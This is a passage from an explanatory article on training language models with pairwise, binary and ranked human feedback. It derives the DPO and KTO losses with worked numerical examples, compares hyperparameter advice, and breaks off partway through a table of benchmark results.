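# Training language models on binary, unpaired and ranked feedback: the losses and the models of human judgement behind them

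## What feedback can a language model be trained on, and why are pairs the usual choice?

Preference tuning comes late in the training of a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents and to imitate good answers to instructions. The developer collects people's judgements of the model's answers and adjusts the model to make the answers people like more probable and those they dislike less probable. The judgements usually come as pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses the pairs to train a separate model that scores answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the scoring model and train the language model on the pairs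 directly. This method, DPO, is the standard loss for pairs.

A smaller family of methods doesn't use pairs. Some learn from single answers marked good or bad, some from single answers with a score, and some from rankings of many answers. The best known is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (*KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which is modelled on a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. Each method uses a loss, a formula that turns the model's probabilities and a human label into a number that training reduces. Each loss rests on an assumption about what a human judgement means, and different assumptions can produce different models from the same data.

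### Pairs, thumbs, scores and rankings

To label a pair, a rater reads two answers and picks the better one. Meta collected over a million such comparisons for the chat version of its Llama 2 model, and according to *Llama 2* (2023) it chose the format mainly because it allowed the widest variety of prompts. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, uses pairs because it is difficult to hold a large crowd of users to one grading rubric, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). The site also offers "tie" and "both are bad" buttons. The second lets visitors report that neither answer was good, which they couldn't do by only picking the better one.

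A binary label is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes it as the simplest kind of rating, easy to collect and interpret. It doesn't require a second answer to the same prompt, so a chat product can gather these labels while people use it. The resulting data is unpaired, meaning each prompt comes with one answer and one label. Ethayarajh and colleagues call such data "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect" than preferences.

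It is hard to say how much cheaper it is to rate single answers than to compare pairs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult queries, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. Most of the effort evidently went into reading and weighing the texts, but the paper leaves open whether an annotator could read one answer instead of two. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected 4,000 ratings of single answers and 2,000 pairwise judgements from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for about $1,000 in all, at $18 an hour. That averages 17 cents a judgement, or some 33 seconds if the whole sum went on wages. The gap between 33 and 419 seconds probably reflects the texts and the care taken over them far more than the format. If reading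 accounts for most of the cost, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings save the most money when they come from the user who asked the question, because that person reads the answer anyway.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are easier to collect than comparisons, but their meaning is less clear. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies a related problem outside model training, how to pick the best items from a large pool, and allows for both kinds of feedback. Goldberger and Rudi note that evaluators can mean different things by a thumbs-up, since one person gives it to anything usable and another keeps it for excellence. A pairwise comparison has a clear meaning, but it only ranks one item relative to another. If the two items are the worst in the pool, even a confident verdict between them gives almost no information about which items are good. They propose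 using thumbs early, for a rough sorting, and comparisons later, to separate the close contenders.

A score is a number given to a single answer. It may be a person's rating on a scale, the output of a reward model, or the result of an automatic check, such as the share of tests that a piece of code passes. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) argues that converting scores into preferences loses information, since "A passes more tests than C" omits how many tests each one passed. Developers have nonetheless built pairs from numerical values on purpose in several projects listed in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), so pairs cannot be popular only because raters find them easy.

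In a ranking, a rater orders several answers to one prompt from best to worst. A ranking of five answers implies ten pairs, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that producing the ranking is faster than labelling each pair independently. This is plausible because the rater doesn't have to keep rereading the same answers. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) rates rankings as more informative than pairs and about as easy to collect. Neither format records how strongly the rater prefers one answer to another.

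### Reward, drift and the constant Z(x)

In all these methods, the *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning. The *log-ratio* of an answer is $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if it has made it less probable.

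Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. (A real prompt has more possible answers than anyone could list, each with a minuscule probability, but the arithmetic is the same.) Partway through training, the probabilities stand like this:

| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.693 |

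The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average log-ratio over the policy's own answers, which here is 0.6 × 0.182 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.693) = 0.040. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. C's probability has halved, but C contributes little to the average because the policy now produces it only one time in ten.

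Now let $r(x,y)$ be the reward, a number for how good people find the answer. Preference tuning normally aims for a policy that earns a high reward without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy can move further from that model to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

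This problem has an exact solution. Since the KL divergence is an average log-ratio, both terms fit inside one average, and the objective for a prompt becomes

$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. It is positive everywhere and fails only to sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution:

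$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the KL term depends on the policy $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one.

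The normalising constant $Z(x)$ looks like bookkeeping, but it has a meaning. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

An answer should therefore become more probable exactly when its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is also the highest value the objective can reach on that prompt. This threshold depends on the prompt. With $\beta=1$, the policy in the table is optimal if the rewards of A, B and C are 1.182, 1 and 0.307. Then $Z(x)=2.718$ and the threshold $\log Z(x)$ is 1, which equals B's reward, so B's probability is unchanged.

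### How a pair removes Z(x)

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. DPO avoids it by way of an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model holds that the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

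Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning. (The Plackett-Luce model extends the assumption to rankings.) Rafailov and colleagues then substitute the rearranged solution for each reward. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so each reward contains the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a probability in terms of log-ratios alone. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other, and taking the negative logarithm, they get the DPO loss:

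$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The log-ratio times $\beta$ thus acts as a reward and is usually called the implied reward. Suppose a rater prefers A to C in the running example, with $\beta=1$. The implied rewards are 0.182 for A and −0.693 for C, so the gap is 0.875 and the DPO probability that A beats C is 0.706. The loss is −log 0.706 = 0.348, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when every log-ratio was zero and the probability was one half. If the rater had preferred C, the loss would be 1.224. Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight equal to $\beta$ times the probability of the wrong order. For A over C that weight is 0.294, and it shrinks as the gap grows.

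Pairs have a more important advantage than convenience, because they can reveal everything about a prompt's rewards except their overall level, which the training objective doesn't use. If a developer adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt, the Bradley-Terry probabilities don't change, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that the optimal policy doesn't change either.

That argument is about the optimum, but training uses only a few answers per prompt. The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, not on their individual values. Suppose the policy moves to 0.48 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.04 for C. A, the answer the rater liked, is now less probable than it was under the reference model, yet the DPO probability that A beats C has risen to 0.828 and the loss has fallen to 0.189. The lost probability has gone to B, which nobody rated. Matrenok and colleagues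 describe this as a frequent side effect of losses on relative rewards, with both answers in the pair losing probability to answers outside the data. They add that a pair can also consist of two good answers or two bad ones, and the loss still pushes one up and the other down.

### A single answer needs a baseline

The cancellation doesn't happen when there is only one answer. Suppose the only feedback on the prompt is that B scored 1, and $\beta=1$. Whether B should become more or less probable depends on the scores A and C deserve, which the feedback doesn't include. If they each deserve 0, the optimal policy raises B's probability from the reference model's 0.3 to 0.538. If they each deserve 3, it lowers B's probability to 0.055.

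Thumbs-up labels have the same problem. Suppose people give a thumbs-up with probability $\sigma(r(x,y)-t)$, where $t$ is the reward at which an answer has an even chance of approval. Substituting for the reward as before gives $\sigma\big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-t\big)$. Both the prompt's term $\beta\log Z(x)$ and the rater's threshold $t$ are unknown, and a single label is not enough to separate them.

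$Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, so the direct way to estimate it is to draw many answers, score them and take the mean. Matrenok and colleagues calculated that if rewards followed a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ were 0.1, a usable estimate would need about $10^{40}$ samples. Because of the exponential, the average at that $\beta$ depends almost entirely on answers some ten standard deviations better than the typical one, and no feasible sample contains any.

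Another option is to fix the baseline by hand, for instance by pushing every good answer's implied reward above zero and every bad answer's below it. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared four pointwise losses, which similarly treat each answer separately, with four pairwise losses, including DPO, which use the gap within a pair. With all eight tuned on the same data using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pairwise losses had win rates between 19.0% and 21.5% on ArenaHard, a benchmark judged by a language model, and the pointwise losses between 13.5% and 17.3%. At 3 billion parameters the results were mixed. On an easy summarisation task, seven of the eight won more than 90% of comparisons, and a pointwise loss scored highest.

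Their hypothesis, which has some experimental support, is that a pointwise loss keeps shifting all of a prompt's scores up or down together, and this uses capacity the model could have spent on ordering difficult answers correctly. Pairs leave out this shared level of a prompt's rewards. The comparison is decent evidence for preferring pairs when they are available. It is less informative about training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, because every pointwise loss in it trained on both answers in each pair, and KTO was not among the eight.

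Pairs also have a qualified advantage in theory. Lee and colleagues consider scores made up of a part that depends on the answer, a part that depends only on the prompt, and noise. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is a prompt-only part. If we fit raw scores with a model that cannot represent this part, an error can remain however much data we have. Fitting the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt cancels the prompt-only part and so removes that error. But differencing can make the estimate noisier, for example when the answers to a prompt differ little in the features the model uses. Lee and colleagues find that, for linear models, neither approach is better in every case.

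A developer with several scored answers to each prompt can cancel $\log Z(x)$ without forming pairs. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) subtracts from each answer's reward the mean reward of the other answers to the same prompt, and does the same with the implied rewards, so that term drops out of the squared error. This doesn't work for a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in which each prompt occurs once, because there are no other answers to supply the baseline. For its baseline, KTO instead uses an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is 0.040 in the running example.

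## How does KTO turn a thumbs-up or thumbs-down into a loss?

Ethayarajh and colleagues took KTO's baseline and the shape of its loss function from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome by how far it falls above or below a level they treat as normal, and losing an amount affects them more than gaining the same amount. In KTO, the outcome is an answer's log-ratio and the normal level is the baseline. Training raises the log-ratios of answers with a thumbs-up and lowers those of answers with a thumbs-down, and a curve adapted from the theory determines how much each further change reduces the loss.

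### The value function for money

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, set out the version of the theory that KTO uses. The *reference point* is the level that separates gains from losses. In a money gamble it is normally the sum the person already has. Sensitivity diminishes on both sides of it, so the step from winning nothing to winning $100 feels larger than the step from $1,000 to $1,100. People also show *loss aversion*, which makes the curve steeper for losses than for gains. The *value function* combines these properties. For an outcome $z$ and a reference point $z_0$, the felt value is

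$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z\ge z_0\\[2pt] -\lambda\,(z_0-z)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z<z_0\end{cases}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much the curve bends and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much more losses count.

To measure these numbers, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford and paid each a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions at a computer. A typical screen showed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, along with seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second set of seven, more closely spaced, then narrowed down the sure amount that the student considered equal in value to the gamble. The median value was $36 for an even chance of winning $100, and a sure loss of $42 for an even chance of losing $100. The students were therefore cautious about gains and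 willing to gamble to avoid losses. In questions that mixed gains and losses, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

Tversky and Kahneman then fitted the curve to each student's choices. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median loss-aversion coefficient was 2.25. With these numbers, a gain of $100 has a felt value of 57.5, a gain of $200 has a felt value of 105.9, and a loss of $100 has a felt value of −129.5.

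An exponent of 0.88 bends the value function only slightly. On its own, it would put the value of an even chance of $100 at about $45, well above the observed $36. Most of the remaining caution comes from the theory's weighting function, which describes how people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave it out because a person rating an answer doesn't see the probabilities from which the model drew it. KTO therefore takes only the value function from the theory, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated from students' choices about hypothetical sums of money.

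### From money to log-ratios

KTO replaces money with the log-ratio $\rho(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Raters don't see this number, but for the optimal policy, $\beta\rho(x,y)$ equals the reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. After successful training, a higher log-ratio therefore means a better answer to the same prompt.

Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the power curve with the logistic function $\sigma$, because the exponent makes optimisation numerically unstable. They don't explain the instability, but a likely cause is the slope of $z^{0.88}$, which is $0.88/z^{0.12}$ and grows without limit as $z$ approaches the reference point at zero. Training starts with every log-ratio at exactly zero. The logistic also flattens in both directions away from the reference point, but its slope never exceeds 1/4.

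The two curves differ considerably far from the reference point. Between one and five units away, the slope of the power curve falls by 18%, while the slope of $\sigma(z)$ falls by 97%. Beyond that, $\sigma(z)$ is practically flat. Tversky and Kahneman's value function has no upper limit, so another $100 is always worth something, whereas KTO's is bounded above and below.

KTO applies the logistic function to $\beta$ times the distance from the reference point, so a larger $\beta$ makes the curve flatten sooner. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe $\beta$ as a control on risk aversion. Suppose someone must choose between a sure gain of 2 and an even chance of 0 or 4. With $\beta=1$, the sure gain has a value of $\sigma(2)=0.881$ and the gamble has an average value of 0.741, so the person clearly prefers the sure gain. With $\beta=0.1$, the two values are 0.550 and 0.549, and the person is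 almost indifferent. For losses, a larger $\beta$ makes gambling more attractive.

In KTO, $\beta$ is part of the value function, whereas in DPO it comes from the penalty on drifting away from the reference model, though Ethayarajh and colleagues report a similar effect in practice. With a large $\beta$, the value function flattens after a small change in an answer's log-ratio, so the training signal for that answer fades sooner.

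KTO also handles loss aversion differently from prospect theory, where $\lambda$ applies to any outcome below the reference point. KTO instead weights each answer by its label, using $\lambda_D$ ("desirable") for answers that raters marked good and $\lambda_U$ ("undesirable") for answers they marked bad. An answer with a thumbs-up keeps the weight $\lambda_D$ even while its log-ratio is below the reference point, where prospect theory would treat it as a loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify this by the intended end state of training, in which every good answer is above the reference point and every bad one is below it, so weighting by label is equivalent to weighting by side. Both weights are 1 by default, and because the logistic is symmetrical about its midpoint, KTO then has no loss aversion.

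Ethayarajh and colleagues define a broad family of *human-aware losses*, in which a value function takes the gap between an answer's implied reward and a reference point, the average implied reward of some comparison answers. DPO belongs to this family, and its only comparison answer is the loser of the pair. A thumbs-up comes with no loser, so for KTO they assume that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written. The reference point is then the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers, each weighted by its probability, which is the KL divergence.

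At the optimum this reference point has a simple meaning. Averaging the equation for the reward over the policy's answers, and subtracting the result from the equation for one answer, removes $\beta\log Z(x)$:

$$\beta\big(\rho(x,y)-\mathrm{KL}\big)=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

An answer is above the reference point exactly when its reward exceeds the average reward of the policy's answers. In the running example, rewards of 1.182, 1 and 0.307 make the policy optimal, and their average under the policy is 1.040. Only A's reward is higher. B falls 0.040 below the reference point, so it counts as a slight loss even though its probability hasn't changed.

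### The loss, with numbers

Putting these pieces together gives the value of a labelled answer:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if a rater marked } y \text{ good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\rho(x,y))\big) & \text{if a rater marked } y \text{ bad}\end{cases}\qquad z_0=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KTO loss is the average, over the labelled data, of the weight minus the value:

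$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights matches the label. Subtracting the value from $\lambda_y$, rather than simply negating it, only keeps the loss from going negative. For a bad answer, the sign inside the logistic flips, so the value rises as the log-ratio falls. In that case, $v$ is better understood as satisfaction that the model now avoids the answer than as liking for the answer.

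The running example uses $\beta=1$ and sets both weights to 1, and its reference point is 0.040. A's log-ratio of 0.182 is 0.142 above the reference point, so a thumbs-up for A gives a value of 0.536 (from the unrounded figures) and a loss of 0.464. C's log-ratio of −0.693 is 0.733 below the reference point, so a thumbs-down for C gives a value of 0.676 and a loss of 0.324. At the start of training, every log-ratio and the reference point were zero, so each answer had a loss of 0.5. The policy has improved on both labels since then, and more on C's.

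| Answer | Distance from reference point | Loss if good | Loss if bad | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.142 | 0.464 | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| B | −0.040 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.250 |
| C | −0.733 | 0.676 | 0.324 | 0.219 |

The last column shows how strongly each labelled answer pulls on the model in the next training step.

### Why the gradient fades at both ends

The slope of the logistic function at any point is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, and the chain rule multiplies it by $\beta$. The reference model is frozen, and KTO also treats $z_0$ as a constant during each step, so the gradient of the log-ratio is simply the gradient of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$. With $z=\rho(x,y)-z_0$, the gradient of the loss on one answer is

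$$\mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

with a minus sign for a good answer and a plus sign for a bad one. Training moves the model against the gradient, so it raises the log-probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones.

The weight in the table above, $\sigma(\beta z)(1-\sigma(\beta z))$, peaks at 1/4 when the log-ratio equals the reference point and shrinks towards zero in both directions, because the value curve is flat at both ends. A small improvement therefore adds little value to a good answer far above the reference point, which already has nearly the maximum, or to one far below it, which has almost none. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an answer's contribution to the gradient vanishes at both extremes, provided the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded.

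DPO behaves differently when the model is badly wrong. Its weight approaches $\beta$ as the error grows. The table below leaves out the factor $\beta$, and a negative number in the first column means that the policy disagrees with the label:

| $\beta z$ for a good answer in KTO, or the gap between winner and loser in DPO | KTO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
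| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Both DPO and KTO give little weight to examples where the model already clearly agrees with the label. When the model strongly disagrees with it, DPO gives the example the most weight and KTO gives it very little, whether the label was a mistake or the answer was just hard to learn. At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, a log-ratio must be 20 away from the reference point before KTO's weight drops to 42% of its peak. A long answer can get that far because its log-ratio is a sum over all its tokens (the words and word fragments the model generates), and it has hundreds of them.

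Ethayarajh and colleagues hold $z_0$ constant when computing the gradient, which makes training more stable. As a result, the label alone determines whether KTO pushes an answer up or down, and the reference point affects only how strongly. Suppose $\beta=1$ and a good answer has a log-ratio of 3. With a reference point of 0, its weight is 0.045. If the reference point rises to 3, the weight returns to its maximum of 0.25. For a bad answer at −3, the same rise cuts the weight from 0.045 to 0.002. With a higher reference point, KTO therefore keeps pushing good answers up for longer and stops pushing bad ones down sooner.

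This complicates Ethayarajh and colleagues' intuition for the method. They argue that if the model makes good answers more likely "in a blunt manner", the KL divergence rises too and no progress follows, so the model has to learn what specifically makes an answer good. The loss does behave this way, since it doesn't fall when the log-ratio and $z_0$ rise together. But no gradient passes through $z_0$, so the training step doesn't penalize a blunt change. The good answer keeps its full weight, and training continues to make it more likely.

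The baseline doesn't fully solve the problem of learning from a single answer, either. If a user gives B a thumbs-up, B's own term in the KTO loss pushes B's probability up, even when A and C should score much higher and the optimal policy would make B less probable. B becomes less probable only if the loss pushes other answers up strongly enough to take probability away from it.

### Estimating the reference point

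Estimating the KL divergence properly would mean generating fresh answers from the policy at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues use a shortcut based on the *microbatch*, the handful of examples that the computer processes together. The training code shifts the answers by one place, so each prompt gets the next prompt's answer and the last prompt gets the first answer. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero:

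$$\hat z_0=\max\left(0,\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi(y_{j}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{j}\mid x_i)}\right),\qquad j=(i \bmod m)+1$$

Suppose a microbatch contains a question about boiling eggs, a question about income tax and a request for a poem, each with its answer. The code computes the log-ratio of the tax answer as a reply to the egg question, of the poem as a reply to the tax question, and of the egg answer as a reply to the poem request. If these are 0.30, −0.12 and 0.06, the reference point for all three examples is their average, 0.08. If they are 0.10, −0.35 and −0.05, the reference point is 0 because the average, −0.10, is negative.

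KTO estimates how far a model has drifted by using the log-ratios of mismatched answers, such as an egg recipe paired with a request for a poem. The log-ratios of the matching answers would be simpler to use, since the code has to compute them anyway. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid them because datasets often contain answers chosen as clear examples of good or bad, and the log-ratios of those answers are unusually large. The code library *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)* includes a teaching version of the loss, labelled as a fake in the README, that does use matching answers, with separate averages for the good and the bad ones. If the log-ratios of all the good answers in a batch rise by the same amount, that baseline rises with them and their values don't change.

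The shortcut is biased for several reasons. The KL divergence averages over the policy's own answers to a prompt, whereas the estimate uses dataset answers written for other prompts. The estimate also gives every prompt in the microbatch the same reference point, although the model may have changed a great deal on one and hardly at all on another. Replacing negative averages with zero reduces noise but adds an upward bias. The policy may also learn to make bad answers less probable after any prompt, which lowers the mismatched log-ratios and can make the estimate too low.

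Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that a person's reference point would also be biased. People judge by what comes easily to mind, so a rater would give too much weight to answers they had recently assessed, relevant or not. The analogy is loose because a microbatch can combine answers judged by many raters, and nothing in the method connects its contents to what any one of them had recently read.

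Using one number per batch has some theoretical support. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to diffusion language models, which generate text over repeated passes and don't provide exact log-probabilities. It finds that a baseline computed over the whole batch is the best constant baseline for that batch. The result covers only constant baselines, so giving each prompt its own baseline could still help.

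A developer can sometimes skip the estimate and set the reference point $z_0$ to zero, which saves the extra pass through the model that the mismatched pairs require. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the estimate to fall to zero quickly if the reference model comes from supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate good answers) on the same good answers that KTO uses. The model has already learned those answers, and the probability it removes from the bad ones tends to spread widely, so it diverges little from the reference model. They consider the estimate necessary when there was no supervised fine-tuning or it used other data.

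### Settings

Many developers run KTO through TRL, an open-source training library. Its documentation page, Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, uses the same loss but gives somewhat different advice:

| Setting | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.1 in most cases; range 0.01 to 0.5 | default 0.1 |
| Examples per update | 8 to 128 | 16 to 128 |
| Examples per microbatch | at least 2 | at least 4; default 8 |
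| Weighted good to weighted bad examples | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.33 |
| Learning rate | start at $5\times10^{-6}$ | default $10^{-6}$; range $5\times10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ |

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ below 0.1 when the model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same data, and above 0.1 when the starting model is very good. In their tests on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the best $\beta$ was 0.05 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after supervised fine-tuning and 0.25 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. They warn that the best $\beta$ for DPO may not be the best for KTO.

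The size of the microbatch matters because the reference point is estimated from it. A microbatch of one has no other answer to pair with the prompt, and a microbatch of two averages only two log-ratios. Adding up the gradients of many microbatches before updating the model, as developers often do, doesn't improve the estimate, because each microbatch has its own reference point. Hugging Face therefore warns that a small microbatch gives a poor KL estimate even when the total number of examples per update is large. TRL reads the data in a fixed order because it prepares the mismatched pairs in advance and shuffling would break them up. TRL also offers an alternative loss for binary labels that doesn't estimate the KL divergence.

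The two weights correct for an imbalance between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples, the rule that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend is

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac{3}{2}$$

With 900 thumbs-up, 100 thumbs-down and $\lambda_D=1$, this means setting $\lambda_U$ between 6 and 9, or between 6.75 and 9 under Hugging Face's narrower range. Ethayarajh and colleagues found the interval by trial. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on imbalanced samples from three public datasets of human feedback, and a ratio of 1 to 1 worked best on UltraFeedback.

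These ratios give good answers at least as much total weight as bad ones, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's coefficient of 2.25 would give bad ones much more. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. For a task such as preventing toxic output, they expect that a ratio below 1 may work better.

The two sources disagree on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that results depend on it more than on any other setting, and that KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times the rate that suits DPO. They recommend starting at $5\times10^{-6}$, and the example run in *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)* uses that rate with $\beta=0.1$. At that $\beta$, Hugging Face advises against going above $10^{-6}$ for most models, and it recommends even lower rates for a smaller $\beta$. Ethayarajh and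 colleagues, however, use $5\times10^{-6}$ in all six configurations they recommend after their tests on UltraFeedback, including two with $\beta=0.05$. Both sources assume the AdamW optimiser, so the choice of optimiser doesn't explain the gap.

Published results support the higher figure, though only for models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the documentation gives no experiments for its limit. A developer with an unfamiliar model could reasonably start at $10^{-6}$ and test higher rates. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the implied rewards of bad answers fall at a suitable rate, while those of good answers rise or stay level. If both fall, the rate is too high. TRL records the average reward for good and bad answers separately during training, so a developer can spot the problem before the run ends.

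## How well does KTO do against training on pairs?

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO assuming that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down teaches a model less than a comparison, and that developers could make up the difference with more data. When they trained models with KTO and DPO on the same data in 2024, KTO did at least as well. Other researchers have since found smaller and less consistent differences between the methods.

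### The 2024 experiments

The main experiment used seven models: Pythia with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and Llama with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined three public preference datasets, Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. DPO trained on the pairs directly. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair and labelled the preferred answer good and the other bad, so $n$ pairs became $2n$ labelled answers. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those that would have been the targets for supervised fine-tuning, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. A win rate of 50% means the model matches those targets, many of them written by people.

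After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without it, KTO had the higher win rate on all three Llama models, and the gap was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity before the choice of loss matters.

Much of the Llama gap is probably due to DPO working badly without supervised fine-tuning. Models trained with DPO alone gave much longer answers, rambled and invented whole conversations with the user, while those trained with KTO alone kept their answers at roughly the original length. Since DPO normally follows supervised fine-tuning, the result is better evidence that KTO can work without that stage than that it outperforms DPO in ordinary use.

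Even that tolerance varies. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, Llama models trained with KTO alone were competitive with models that had supervised fine-tuning first. In later runs on UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also did about equally well either way. But a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 20.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, without the extra stage and 32.4 with it. (The two Qwen runs also used different values of $\beta$.)

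The most striking numbers come from a separate experiment with Zephyr, a model based on Mistral 7B. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from its supervised version and trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback:

| Test | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
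| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
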